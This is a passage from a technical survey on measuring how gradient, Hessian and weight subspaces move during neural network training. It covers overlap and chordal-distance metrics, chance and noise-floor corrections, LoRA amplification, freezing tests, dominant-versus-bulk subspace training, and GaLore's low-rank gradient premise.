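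(1/k) Σ ‖Pvᵢ‖²,

which is the average of cos²θᵢ. To compare LoRA's input factors from different runs, Hu and colleagues used

‖U_AᵀU_B‖²_F / min(i, j),

where U_A has i columns, U_B has j, and the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If i = j, this is the same number as the overlap. If they differ, a value of 1 means that the larger subspace contains the smaller one.

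Thomas (2026), in *No Subspace to Track*, studies optimizers such as GaLore, which save memory by projecting gradients onto a subspace that they recompute at intervals. He measures how far the subspace moves with the chordal distance

√(2r − 2Σ cos θᵢ),

which runs from 0 to √(2r).

The overlap and the distance can rank the same changes differently. Suppose r = 100. If 25 of the angles are zero and 75 are 90 degrees, the overlap is 0.25 and the distance is 87% of its maximum. If all the angles are 60 degrees, the overlap is still 0.25, but the distance is only 71% of its maximum. A plot of the angles would show that a quarter of the subspace has stayed exactly where it was in the first case, while none of it has in the second.

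These measures ignore how strongly a matrix acts in each direction. *LoRA-X* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025) uses subspace overlap to decide where an adapter trained on one model can be attached to another, and its appendix also gives a version weighted by singular values. Suppose two rank-ten matrices share their top direction, with singular value 10, and each matrix's other nine directions have singular value 1 and are perpendicular to the other matrix's. The plain overlap is 0.1, but a similarity weighted by squared singular values is above 0.99. Farhadzadeh and colleagues prefer the plain version because an adapter may strengthen features that have very small singular values in the original matrix.

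### Why matching vectors one by one misleads

Comparing singular vectors one by one, the first before with the first after and so on, can show movement where there is none. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, provided its partner on the other side of the matrix flips too. Thomas points out that if an algorithm returns random signs, ‖U₁ − U₂‖_F is about √(2r) even when the subspace has not moved. That is the same value as for perpendicular subspaces.

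Vectors can also rotate within a subspace that stays fixed. For example, the singular vectors of a 2×2 matrix with 1.0005 and 0.9995 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere lie along the coordinate axes. Changing both zeros to 0.0005 rotates the singular vectors by 22.5 degrees, because the two singular values are nearly equal, but they still span the same plane. Gur-Ari and colleagues found that individual curvature directions sometimes rotated quickly while the dominant subspace was approximately preserved.

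Movement in LoRA's matrices A and B is also hard to measure because BA = (BC)(C⁻¹A) for any invertible matrix C, so both can change while their product stays the same. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares perpendicular unit vectors that span the rows of A or the columns of B. These spans do not depend on C if A and B have full rank.

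The top few singular vectors of A depend on how the product BA is split between B and A. If the two rows of A are perpendicular unit vectors, multiplying the first row by 10 and dividing the first column of B by 10 leaves BA unchanged but makes the first row the top direction of A. Rescaling the second row and column instead makes the second row the top direction. A comparison of only the leading directions should therefore take them from BA. B also starts at zero, so it has no initial subspace from which to measure movement.

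### What two unrelated subspaces would score

On average, a fraction r/d of a unit vector's squared length lies in a random r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, so two random r-dimensional subspaces have an average overlap of r/d. For random subspaces of dimensions i and j, LoRA's measure averages max(i, j)/d. If the subspaces are spanned by all the singular vectors of full-rank square matrices, r equals d and the overlap is always 1.

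We can rescale the overlap so that chance scores 0 and identity scores 1:

(overlap − r/d) / (1 − r/d).

For r = 128, correcting for chance reduces an overlap of 0.3 to 0.16 if d = 768 and to 0.29 if d = 12,288. Thomas multiplies the uncorrected overlap by r and treats the result as the number of directions that two subspaces share. By this count, two unrelated subspaces with r = 128 and d = 768 would share about 21 directions.

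The correction also affects a result about LoRA. Hu and colleagues found that the top four directions of the update to a GPT-3 matrix had a similarity of only about 0.2 with the top 10% of directions in the pretrained matrix. They concluded that the update does not repeat the pretrained matrix's strongest directions. Chance gives 0.1, so the corrected similarity is about 0.11, which supports their conclusion better than the raw 0.2 does.

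An overlap can be clearly above chance and still be small. For r = 128 and d = 768, random pairs of subspaces have an average overlap of 0.167, with a standard deviation of about 0.0015. An overlap of 0.18 would be very unlikely by chance, but the two subspaces would still be mostly different.

The chordal distance also has a chance level, which is below its maximum of √(2r). Random matrix theory gives about 80% of the maximum for two unrelated subspaces with r = 128 and d = 768. For d = 2,048, the width of Pythia-1B, the figure falls from 95% at r = 32 to 83% at r = 256. Thomas reports 96.7% to 99.6% for successive subspaces at these ranks, which is further apart than unrelated subspaces. Matching unrelated singular vectors one by one, after aligning their signs, would give about 99%. The reported figures may therefore come from such a calculation, which gives only an upper bound on the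 chordal distance.

### Separating movement from sampling noise

A gradient from a small batch is an estimate, and so is its top subspace. Two estimates can differ even if nothing has moved. Thomas measures this noise floor by removing time from the comparison:

1. Save the model at one step and turn off dropout.
2. Compute the gradient on two batches with no examples in common. Each should be as large as the batches in the comparison over time.
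3. Find the top r singular directions of each gradient and the distance between the two subspaces. Repeat this with other pairs of batches and average the results.
4. Compute the distance between subspaces from different steps in the same way. Only a distance above the floor is evidence of movement.

For his main measurement, Thomas drew 128 batches of eight 512-token sequences from separate parts of a Wikipedia dataset. He repeated the measurement at five checkpoints because the floor can change during training. The floor accounted for most of the apparent movement in his experiments.

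The floor is high when the singular values on either side of the cutoff are close together. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits the rotation of a subspace to roughly the size of the disturbance divided by the gap between those values. For a disturbance of 0.01, a gap of 1 limits the rotation to about 0.01 radians, while a gap of 0.005 gives no limit.

If the distance equals the floor, batches of this size are too noisy to show whether the underlying subspace is still. One can use larger batches, or the whole training set, as Gur-Ari and colleagues did for both gradients and curvature. Averaging the estimates over many steps is riskier, because a running average changes slowly by construction.

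The weights have no sampling noise of this kind, since each training step produces one exact matrix. But one can check whether a second run finds the same directions. Hu and colleagues compared LoRA's input factors trained with r = 8 and r = 64 in GPT-3. The two runs shared one leading direction with a similarity above 0.5, whereas two random directions would average about 0.00008. The other directions overlapped much less, and Hu and colleagues suggest that these may be mostly noise accumulated during training.

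Another possibility is that they are left over from A's random start. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large several times and found that the trained A's were similar when they started from the same values, even on different tasks, and dissimilar when they started from different values, even on the same task. A high similarity between two trained matrices can therefore reflect a shared starting point.

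### How large is the change?

The ratio ‖ΔW‖/‖W0‖ measures how much a matrix has changed relative to its initial size, and its value depends on the norm used. The Frobenius norm, √(Σσᵢ²), combines all the singular values. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch a unit vector.

Take a 4096 × 4096 matrix W0 with independent random entries of mean zero and variance 1/4096. Training adds the rank-one update ΔW = 0.5uvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors unrelated to W0.

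| Quantity | W0 | Update | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 64 | 0.5 | 0.8% |
| Spectral norm | about 2 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Length of the output for the input v | about 1 | 0.5 | about 50% |
| Typical length of the output for a random unit input | about 1 | 0.008 | 0.8% |

The Frobenius ratio gives the typical effect on inputs that point in random directions, but training inputs are not random relative to the update. One gradient step on an input x changes W by −ηgxᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output, so the update acts most strongly on x itself. Even the spectral ratio understates the effect on v here, because it divides by the most that W0 stretches any input, which is about twice as much as it stretches v.

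Earlier work on optimizers often kept each layer's update proportional to its weights in Frobenius norm. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) argues for the spectral norm instead, because updates and weight matrices have very different spectra. To match the spectral rule, the Frobenius rule needs an extra factor of 1/√n, where n is the smaller of the layer's two widths. That factor is 1.6% at width 4,096 and 0.8% at width 16,384. So a Frobenius ratio that shrinks with width does not by itself show that training is becoming lazy.

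One also has to state how many steps the ratio covers. Suppose each step changes a matrix by 0.01% of its initial norm. After 100,000 steps, the total change is 1,000% if all the steps point the same way, 3.2% if they point in independent random directions, and at most 0.01% if each step cancels the one before. A small per-step ratio therefore does not imply a small cumulative one. Chen and Luo's comparison of singular vectors at adjacent steps had the same problem. To show that weights are effectively frozen, one has to measure how far they are from the values at which the analysis fixes them.

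Weight decay can also produce a large ratio with little or no effect on the network's output. If it shrinks every entry of a matrix by 10%, both norm ratios are 10%, but a normalization right after the layer can cancel the change. In that case the angle between the old and new weights is a better measure, and here it is zero.

### LoRA's amplification factor

Hu and colleagues also compared LoRA's update ΔW with the part of W0 that acts in the same directions. Their amplification factor is

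‖ΔW‖_F / ‖UᵀW0V‖_F,

where the columns of U and V are the top r left and right singular vectors of ΔW. The denominator measures how strongly W0 already maps the update's input directions to its output directions. The table uses their values for the query matrix in the 48th of GPT-3's 96 layers, whose Frobenius norm is 61.95. The last three rows follow from the others.

| Quantity | r = 4 | r = 64 |
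|---|---|---|
| Size of the update, ‖ΔW‖_F | 6.91 | 3.57 |
| ‖UᵀW0V‖_F | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| The same with random U and V | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Norm ratio (Frobenius) | 11% | 6% |
| Amplification factor | 21.6 | 1.9 |
| Factor for a random update of the same size | about 340 | about 11 |

The factors agree with the paper's 21.5 and "around 2". The entries for random directions match their expected values of 0.020 and 0.32, given by 61.95 × r/12,288.

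Hu and colleagues conclude that LoRA strongly amplifies features that the pretrained model has learned but does not emphasize. The factor of 21.6 is weak evidence for this, since an update in random directions would have an even larger factor, about 340. In the 4096 × 4096 example, the factor is typically about 32 even though the update is unrelated to W0. The output for the input v changes by only half, because W0 sends v mostly to output directions that the factor's denominator leaves out.

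Better evidence is that 0.32 is 16 times the chance value, so the update's directions are related to W0. At r = 64, the corresponding multiple is about 6. These norms still don't show whether the update strengthens or weakens a feature, because replacing ΔW with −ΔW leaves every number in the table unchanged. The sum of the products of matching entries in ΔW and W0 would change sign under that replacement.

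### Freezing the parameters and comparing

Unlike these measurements, a freezing test shows whether the movement matters to the result, though only for the outcome it measures. If an analysis assumes that the parameters are fixed, one can unfreeze them and check whether its conclusion still holds.

*Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about a two-layer network W₂φ(W₁x) with K outputs and a smooth activation φ, assuming that W₂ stays at its initial value. The theorem bounds how much W₁ can change at each step outside a small block, in coordinates determined by the initial weights and the first gradient.

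In their experiment, W₁ was a 72 × 64 matrix and there were four outputs, which made the block 16 × 8, or 2.8% of the entries. If the change in W₁ were spread evenly, the block would account for 2.8% of the squared change. They trained W₁ by full-batch gradient descent on 1,000 synthetic examples with three activation functions, and averaged the results over ten runs. With W₂ frozen, the block accounted for almost all of the squared change in W₁. They then trained W₂ as well, with the same data, architecture and training method, and the results were nearly identical.

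In this setup, the changes in W₁ are concentrated whether or not W₂ is frozen. The test does not show that W₂ moved little, or that the two versions learned the same function, since networks with the same pattern of changes in W₁ can still reach different test errors.

Xu, Yaras and colleagues also tested how well a network performs without the rest of its weights. They trained narrow networks whose inner matrices were only 2K × 2K and whose outer factors started in the subspaces they had identified. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, a four-layer version matched the full network's test loss and accuracy almost exactly. A version that started in random subspaces of the same size did noticeably worse, so the choice of subspace mattered as well as its dimension. The narrow network removes the remaining weights instead of fixing them, and its outer factors can still rotate,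 so this is not a pure test of freezing.

The result can also depend on which other parameters can adapt. The same paper replaced the final layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, with a narrow version and trained it on CIFAR-10. When the convolutional layers were also trained, accuracy was very close to that of the full model. When they were frozen, the narrow version was about 5 to 10 percentage points worse. The convolutional layers had probably compensated for the restriction when they were trained.

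One can also train all the parameters and then reset one group to its starting values, which takes less compute than training again with that group frozen. The two tests can give different results because the other parameters have adapted to the group's movement. In the two-weight network f = au, with u starting at 0.1 and ε = 0.01, resetting u after joint training drops the output from 1 to 0.31. If u is frozen from the start, the output still reaches 1 but takes about eight times as long, so the movement of u speeds up training but isn't needed for the final fit.

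Subramanian and colleagues set weights to zero, which tests whether the network depends on the weights' values but not whether the weights had to change during training.

### Judging a freezing claim

The cheaper checks come first in this procedure.

1. State which parameters the claim covers, over which steps, for which outcome and with what tolerance.
2. Measure the cumulative change from the frozen value in both Frobenius and spectral norm. A large spectral ratio shows that the layer now treats some input very differently. A small one does not rule out a large effect on the network's output, because later layers may magnify it.
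3. Measure how much the layer's outputs change on real inputs. This catches updates aligned with the data, but it does not cover other inputs or the effect on later training.
4. If the claim concerns a subspace, compare its overlap with chance, and with the noise floor if it comes from sampled gradients. An overlap well above chance shows that some directions persist, but not that learning depends on them.
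5. Train with the parameters frozen and with them free, using several random seeds and tuning the learning rate separately for each version. This is the direct test of whether their movement matters, and its answer holds for the chosen outcome, the training period and the other parameters left free.

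## Does learning happen in the subspace that holds most of the gradient?

A network with 90,000 weights can have a gradient that lies almost entirely in ten directions. If the network also learned only in those directions, we could treat the rest of weight space as frozen. Researchers suggested something close to this in 2018, but later freezing tests contradicted it.

The ten directions come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each of its eigenvectors is a direction in weight space, and the eigenvalue λ is the curvature of the loss along it. Levent Sagun and colleagues found in 2016 and 2017 that the Hessian of a classifier has a few large eigenvalues and many near zero. The number of large ones depends on the task. Gur-Ari and colleagues found ten in a small network that sorted the handwritten digits of MNIST into ten classes, but only two when they relabelled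 the same images as even or odd. For a task with k classes, the dominant subspace is usually the span of the top k eigenvectors, and the bulk subspace is everything perpendicular to it.

### The case for a tiny subspace

Gur-Ari and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to train a fully connected network on MNIST, and a convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They measured what fraction of the gradient's squared length lay in the dominant subspace. The MNIST network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and 89,610 weights in total. Before training, the top 20 eigenvectors accounted for 20% of the gradient's squared length. After 50 steps, the top ten accounted for 93% and the next ten for 1%.

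To cover more settings, they used a measure that takes less compute, the cosine between the gradient g and the product Hg, where H is the Hessian. This cosine averaged between 0.86 and 0.99 late in training, including in runs with Adam, dropout or random labels. If the bulk has negligible curvature, the square of the cosine is a lower bound on the dominant fraction, so a cosine of 0.86 implies a dominant fraction of at least 74%.

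The dominant subspace also seemed to stay in place. After about 100 steps, its overlap with later dominant subspaces remained high over much longer intervals, while the overlap for the next ten eigenvectors fell quickly.

A small step along −g with learning rate η lowers the loss by about η‖g‖². If the dominant subspace holds 93% of ‖g‖², a step using only the part of g in that subspace should achieve about 93% of the decrease. Gur-Ari and colleagues inferred that learning may happen in a "tiny, slowly-evolving subspace". They cautioned that projecting every update might change the Hessian or make the subspace start moving, and left this for further study.

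They illustrated the idea with a classifier for two tight clusters of points, whose loss is exactly flat in all but two directions. Freezing the bulk is exact in this example because the bulk gradient is zero. In real networks, the bulk gradient is small but not zero.

The claim that the subspace evolves slowly has held up only in part. In *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, Liao and Kyrillidis (2026) point out that nearby checkpoints have similar subspaces whenever the weights have barely moved, so they divide the change in the subspace by the distance the weights travelled. By this measure, the top nine directions were stable in a two-layer network on MNIST and a two-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They were not stable in a three-layer convolutional network with batch normalization, even though the overlap between successive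 checkpoints stayed close to 1. The objection about small weight changes matters less for the 2018 paper's comparisons over long intervals.

Liao and Kyrillidis also explain the number nine. In the two stable networks, the subspace nearly coincides with the span of ten vectors, each the average gradient for one class minus the overall gradient. A weighted sum of these vectors is zero, so they span at most nine dimensions. In the unstable network, the large eigenvalues were no longer clearly separate from the rest.

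### Removing one part of every update

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) ran the test that the 2018 paper had left undone. Their main experiments used three small networks.

| Network | Training data | Dominant dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, width 200 | 5,000 MNIST digits | 10 |
| Convolutional, width 32 | 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 10 |
| Two-layer transformer, width 64 | 1,000 sentences labelled by sentiment | 2 |

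They trained each network by ordinary SGD with batches of 50 until the dominant part made up 95% of the gradient's length, or about 90% of its squared length. They then continued training in three ways and compared the results, using the full updates, only the dominant part of each update, or only the bulk part. They recomputed the dominant subspace at every step, so the last two methods removed one part of each update rather than freezing a fixed set of weights.

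The training loss stopped falling and eventually crept up when updates kept only the dominant part, but it fell about as fast as with full updates when they kept only the bulk part. The networks still had much to learn at the switch, when the convolutional network had a training accuracy of about 53% and the transformer 69%. Dominant-only training also failed with cross-entropy loss, and in the larger VGG-11 and ResNet-8 networks. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same outcome when projecting the averaged update in a method where several machines train separately and periodically average their weights.

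The gradient aligned with the dominant subspace because of batch noise. When Song and colleagues switched the MNIST network to full-batch gradients at the same small learning rate, the share of the gradient in the dominant subspace soon fell to nearly zero, and it rose to nearly one when they switched from full-batch gradients to small batches. Yet the two methods followed similar paths through weight space. The 2018 measurements still reflect batch noise, even though they used the gradient on the whole training set. The noise had already pushed the weights off the path that full-batch training would take, and the full gradient at the displaced point mostly points back toward that path.

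### A steep direction and a shallow one

Song and colleagues reproduce the effect with two weights and the loss

L = ½(1000x² + y²).

Each step uses either L + 100xy or L − 100xy, chosen at random, so the average gradient is that of L. With a learning rate of 0.0001, each step changes x to 0.9x ∓ 0.01y. The shrinking of x and the random term balance when x has a typical size of about 2.3% of y. The slope of L is then about 23y along x and y along the shallow direction, so x holds 99.8% of the squared gradient.

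Over 10,000 steps starting from y = 1, x travels a total distance of about 63 but stays close to zero, while y falls to about 0.37. The large gradients along x keep changing sign and cancel, while the small gradients along y add up.

The first-order argument fails here because it leaves out the second-order effect of each step. To first order, the movement along x lowers the loss by about 0.053y² per step, more than 500 times the 0.0001y² from the movement along y. But the second-order effect, most of it due to noise, raises the loss by the same 0.053y², so moving along x makes no progress on average.

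The table gives the expected loss if we restrict the updates once x has reached this balance at y = 1.

| Updates kept | Loss at the switch | After 10,000 steps | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both directions | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Steep direction only | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Shallow direction only | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

The last row is worse than the first because freezing x preserves its error at the switch, which accounts for about a third of the loss in this example. If the noise is ten times smaller, with ±10xy instead of ±100xy, x still accounts for 84% of the squared gradient but only 0.5% of the loss, so freezing it does little harm at first. The networks were probably closer to the case with less noise, since the MNIST network's loss curves were similar for batch sizes from 50 to 5,000.

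A subspace's share of the squared gradient can differ from its share of the loss because the two weight curvature differently. If cᵢ is the distance from the minimum along eigenvector i and λᵢ is the curvature in that direction, the squared gradient is Σλᵢ²cᵢ² and the loss is ½Σλᵢcᵢ². A tiny displacement in a steep direction can therefore produce most of the gradient while most of the remaining loss lies in other directions, so a high share of the gradient does not justify freezing the complement.

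### When does each kind of update lower the loss?

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, turn this explanation into a condition on the step size. For a quadratic loss with gradient noise of variance κᵢ² along eigenvector i, an update restricted to a subspace changes the expected loss by

−ηΣλᵢ²cᵢ² + ½η²(Σλᵢ³cᵢ² + Σλᵢκᵢ²),

where the sums run over the eigenvectors in that subspace. The update therefore lowers the expected loss only if

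η < 2Σλᵢ²cᵢ² / (Σλᵢ³cᵢ² + Σλᵢκᵢ²).

In the two-weight example at x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the limit on the learning rate is about 0.000077 for the steep direction and 0.4 for the shallow one. The learning rate of 0.0001 lies between these limits, so updating only along the steep direction raises the expected loss, while updating only along the shallow direction lowers it. Without noise, the limit for the steep direction would be 0.002, and updates along it would lower the loss until x reached zero.

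Deng and colleagues also study how the dominant share of the squared gradient changes over time. With a constant step size and a large enough starting displacement, the share first falls, as the steep directions converge, and later settles at a level set by the curvatures, the noise and the step size. When the steps are small and the noise is equal in every direction, that level is the sum of the dominant eigenvalues divided by the sum of all eigenvalues. Suppose 50 of 500 eigenvalues are dominant and each is m times as large as each of the others. The share then settles at 36% for m = 5, 92% for m = 100 and 98% for m = 500. In their simulations with 500 dimensions, the share also fell, then rose to a plateau that was closer to 1 when the gap between the dominant eigenvalues and the others was larger.

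At that plateau, SGD has stopped making average progress in any direction, so the dominant share can be 98% even when no learning is taking place. The theorems about the share assume a quadratic loss and a dominant subspace whose size grows in proportion to the number of weights, but in classifiers its size stays near the number of classes. The step-size condition does not require this proportional growth.

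### The same result without batch noise

Full-batch training can also produce the alignment if the learning rate is large enough to reach the edge of stability, where the weights oscillate along the steepest directions. When Song and colleagues trained the MNIST network with η = 0.1, the dominant share rose to nearly one once the sharpness reached 2/η = 20. Dominant-only updates again stopped reducing the loss, while bulk-only updates worked about as well as full ones.

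An oscillating loss curve is not enough to tell the two causes apart. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) notes that SGD usually oscillates from the start because of noise, even when it is stable. It proposes instead to call the optimizer unstable if it would diverge on the local quadratic approximation, with the curvature held fixed.

Momentum and Adam make the updates less aligned with the dominant subspace. In the MNIST network, the dominant part made up 50% to 80% of the update's length with momentum and 5% to 50% with Adam, but dominant-only training still failed. Song and colleagues also computed an effective learning rate for each subspace, which is the movement against the gradient there divided by the gradient's size. For the transformer with full-batch gradients, these averages over the first 1,000 steps were:

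| Optimizer | Dominant subspace | Bulk subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.007 | 0.083 |
| Adam | 0.0004 | 2.66 |

Training was faster when the bulk rate was higher. Momentum produces this difference because it accumulates gradients that keep their sign and partly cancels those that alternate. The correlation alone does not prove that the bulk rate sets the speed, but *BSFA* (2025) scaled the two parts of SGD's updates separately and found that scaling the bulk part strongly affected convergence speed, while shrinking the dominant part made training smoother. *AMUSE* (2026) found similar effects for Muon, an optimizer that orthogonalizes its updates. Amplifying the bulk part sped up training, and amplifying the dominant part could destabilize it.

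### Can one leave out the dominant updates for good?

In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, Zakarin and Singh (2025) trained networks with bulk-only updates from the first step. At a learning rate of 0.01, a convolutional network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images reached a test accuracy of 54.8% with SGD, 53.9% when the updates left out the top ten directions, and 37.8% when they left out only the top five. At a learning rate of 0.1, a fully connected network reached 41% with SGD and 20% to 33% when the updates left out 20 directions, depending on how many examples they used to estimate the Hessian.

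Some runs diverged at the larger learning rates. Under SGD, the large eigenvalues rose and then levelled off, but under bulk-only training they kept rising, and so did smaller eigenvalues further down the spectrum. Leaving the top 20 directions out of the update does not keep training stable once the 21st is also too steep for the learning rate. Switching to bulk-only updates after 6,000 steps of SGD and raising the learning rate made the loss fall faster at first, but training later became unstable.

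Movement in the dominant subspace thus affects later training even when it does not lower the current loss. Oscillations along the steepest directions normally push the weights towards lower curvature, as in the central flow of Cohen and colleagues. Updates restricted to the bulk stop these oscillations, so the push cannot grow stronger when the curvature rises.

Mini-batch noise can also cause the oscillation. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* (ICML 2026) averages the gradient over noisy movements in the dominant directions and derives a correction term that lowers sharpness. Adding this term to full-batch gradient descent brought its sharpness closer to that of SGD. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) predicts that the noise variance along the steepest direction is inversely proportional to the batch size, and that more of this noise means lower sharpness.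 The measured variance scaled as the batch size to the power −1.21, close to the predicted −1.

Whether one can freeze the dominant directions therefore depends on which outcome one measures and over what period. Song and colleagues show that movement along these directions contributes little to the fall in training loss after the switch, but it affects the curvature, which in turn affects whether a longer run stays stable. It may also affect performance on new data. When Zakarin and Singh varied the weight of each part of the update, they got the lowest training losses with large bulk updates, but the best test accuracies with relatively more weight on the dominant part.

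The early phase is an exception even for the training loss. After a switch to dominant-only updates at step 30, the loss kept falling until about step 50, and it fell more slowly with bulk-only updates over the same steps.

### A different bulk that cannot support training

*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) found that training confined to a subspace called the bulk makes no progress, while training in its complement works about as well as normal training. The paper defines the bulk differently from the freezing test, so the two results need not conflict.

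They trained a network with 4,810 weights on small images of digits and differentiated the final weights with respect to the initial ones. This gives a 4,810 × 4,810 matrix called the training Jacobian. About 3,000 of its singular values were extremely close to 1, with nearly identical left and right singular vectors. A small change to the initial weights along one of these directions remained almost the same after training. We call the span of these directions the unchanged subspace.

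These directions had almost no effect on predictions for test images, although they did affect predictions for random noise. Training within the unchanged subspace could therefore barely change the test predictions, and it failed until the subspace was enlarged to about 4,000 dimensions by adding directions whose singular values were further from 1.

With ten classes, the Hessian's bulk has 4,800 dimensions in this network, while the complement of the unchanged subspace has about 1,810. At least 1,800 of the complement's dimensions must lie within the bulk at any given step, because the dominant subspace has only ten dimensions. The bulk can therefore contain most of the directions in which the network learns, along with many in which it does not.

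The two definitions give different subspaces if we add a third weight z that has no effect on the loss ½(1000x² + y²). If x is the one dominant direction, the Hessian's bulk contains y and z. After gradient flow for a time of 5, the training Jacobian's singular values are practically 0 for x, 0.007 for y and 1 for z, so the unchanged subspace contains only z. Training y and z lowers the loss, but training only z has no effect on it.

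The unchanged subspace also depends on how long training lasts. After a time of 0.01, the singular value for y is 0.99, so y is almost unchanged too. Yet if x and y both started at 1, nearly all of the remaining loss lies along y.

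## Do the gradient directions of a language model stay the same during training?

Adam stores two running averages for every weight. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026) estimates that these take about 8 GB of memory per billion weights. If each matrix's gradient stayed within a few slowly changing directions, an optimizer could store averages for only those directions and treat the rest of the matrix as frozen for a while. *GaLore* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) built an optimizer on this idea, and several later optimizers share its design.

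### How GaLore works

For an m × n weight matrix W with m ≤ n, GaLore repeats four steps:

1. Every T steps, compute the singular value decomposition of the current batch's gradient G, and store its top r left singular vectors as the columns of an m × r matrix P.
2. At every step, project the gradient to get the smaller r × n matrix PᵀG.
3. Run Adam on PᵀG, which gives an r × n update N.
4. Change W by a multiple of PN.

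The part of W perpendicular to the columns of P stays fixed until the next refresh, apart from weight decay. But each refresh brings new directions, so the total change to W can reach full rank, whereas LoRA's cannot. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, Adam stores 33.6 million numbers, and GaLore with r = 1,024 stores 12.6 million, including P.

Zhao and colleagues trained models with the LLaMA architecture from scratch on web text, using T = 200. At 1 billion parameters and r = 512, a quarter of the model's width, GaLore reached a perplexity of 15.64, compared with 15.56 for ordinary Adam and 19.21 for LoRA. At 7 billion parameters, they ran 8-bit versions of GaLore and Adam once each, which reached 14.65 and 14.61 respectively.

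### The argument for a slowly changing subspace

The premise of GaLore is that the gradient has a "slow-changing low-rank structure". In support, Zhao and colleagues show that in a broad class of networks the gradient of W is an average of terms Aᵢ − BᵢWCᵢ, where Aᵢ, Bᵢ and Cᵢ depend on the data and on the other weights. If these matrices stay constant for a while, each step of gradient descent multiplies a component of the gradient by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature along that component. The components with the smallest λ shrink most slowly, so they come to make up most of the gradient, which can then have low rank. With η = 0.01, the squared size of a component with λ = 2 falls by 98% over 200 steps relative to that of a component with λ = 1.

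This argument leaves out sampling noise, because Aᵢ, Bᵢ and Cᵢ are the same at every step. It also fits poorly with the paper's convergence theorem. In the theorem, with P fixed, the projected gradient shrinks fastest where the curvature is large, but in this argument the gradient that remains after a while lies where the curvature is small.

Zhao and colleagues did not expect one subspace to last for a whole run. Their theorem guarantees progress only within the chosen subspace, which they note may stop being important. In their experiments, changing the subspace every 50 to 1,000 steps worked about equally well, and changing it much more or less often slowed training. *SubTrack++* (2025) objects that not all gradients settle into a stable subspace within a few steps.

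### Two estimates at the same step

Thomas tested the premise with the same-step control from the section on measurement, which compares subspaces from two separate batches at the same weights. For r = 128 in Pythia-160M, these subspaces were 0.725 of the maximum distance apart, while unrelated subspaces would be about 0.80 apart. Subspaces from before and after a refresh during training were 0.742 apart, only 0.017 more than in the control, so most of the apparent movement is sampling noise.

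Some of the distance may be real movement rather than noise. When Thomas repeated the control at public checkpoints of the same model, the distance rose from 0.65 at step 1,000 to 0.71 at step 143,000. The 0.742 figure comes from a separate training run. If the subspace moves that far early in training, up to 0.09 of the distance could be real movement, more than the "few percent" he allows for. Measuring both distances at the same step of the same run would settle this.

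By his count, about 39 of the 128 directions are reproducible. He finds fewer in larger models and concludes that the problem gets worse with scale. But his count includes overlap due to chance, which is larger in a narrow model than in a wide one. The table corrects for this and uses a smaller version of his measurement, which gives 38 for Pythia-160M.

| Model | Width | Reported count | Expected by chance | Corrected count |
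|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 50 | 32 | 24 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 38 | 21 | 20 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 25 | 8 | 18 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 21 | 4 | 18 |

After the correction, roughly 20 directions are reproducible at every size. This agrees with Thomas's measurements of the gradient's singular values, in which between a few and about 20 directions account for half of the gradient's squared length. The rest is spread over many more directions, whose shares decline smoothly.

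Same-step distances were 0.71 to 0.81 for GPT-2-large, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3-8B, and 0.53 for an image model. All four models were trained with ordinary Adam, so GaLore's projection did not cause the effect.

### Why the directions are hard to pin down

The Davis–Kahan theorem limits a subspace's rotation by the size of the disturbance divided by the gap between the singular values on either side of the cutoff. This gap is small in the gradients Thomas measured, so the theorem allows large rotations. The 128th singular value is only about 0.5% larger than the 129th, and neighbouring values in the tail differ by at most about 3%. A disturbance of 0.1% of the 128th value could rotate the subspace by up to about 12 degrees, and at 0.5% the theorem gives no limit.

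The small gap alone does not explain why most of the subspace changes, because a tiny disturbance would mix only directions near the cutoff, such as the 127th and the 130th, and leave the 40th in place. Mixing directions far from the cutoff requires noise comparable to the differences in size across a large part of the tail, and the same-step control suggests that the noise is that large.

Averaging gradients from more batches reduces the noise, but slowly. If the tail were pure noise, averaging 64 batches would shrink it eightfold. It shrank only 2.5- to 4-fold, so much of the tail is real signal. Thomas estimates that the kth largest underlying singular value is roughly proportional to k^(−1.2), so even without noise, the 128th would be less than 1% larger than the 129th. The gradient over all the training data has a definite top 128 directions, but finding them would take an enormous sample.

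Partial agreement requires much less data. Each of Thomas's batches has 4,096 tokens, while the 7-billion-parameter run of Zhao and colleagues used 32 times as many per step, about 131,000. Averaging 64 batches cut the same-step distance in Pythia-160M by 24%, to about 0.55 of the maximum. The mean cosine of the principal angles is then about 0.70, compared with 0.47 for single batches and 0.36 for unrelated subspaces. So at realistic batch sizes, a substantial part of the subspace is reproducible, but not all of it.

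### Why GaLore works anyway

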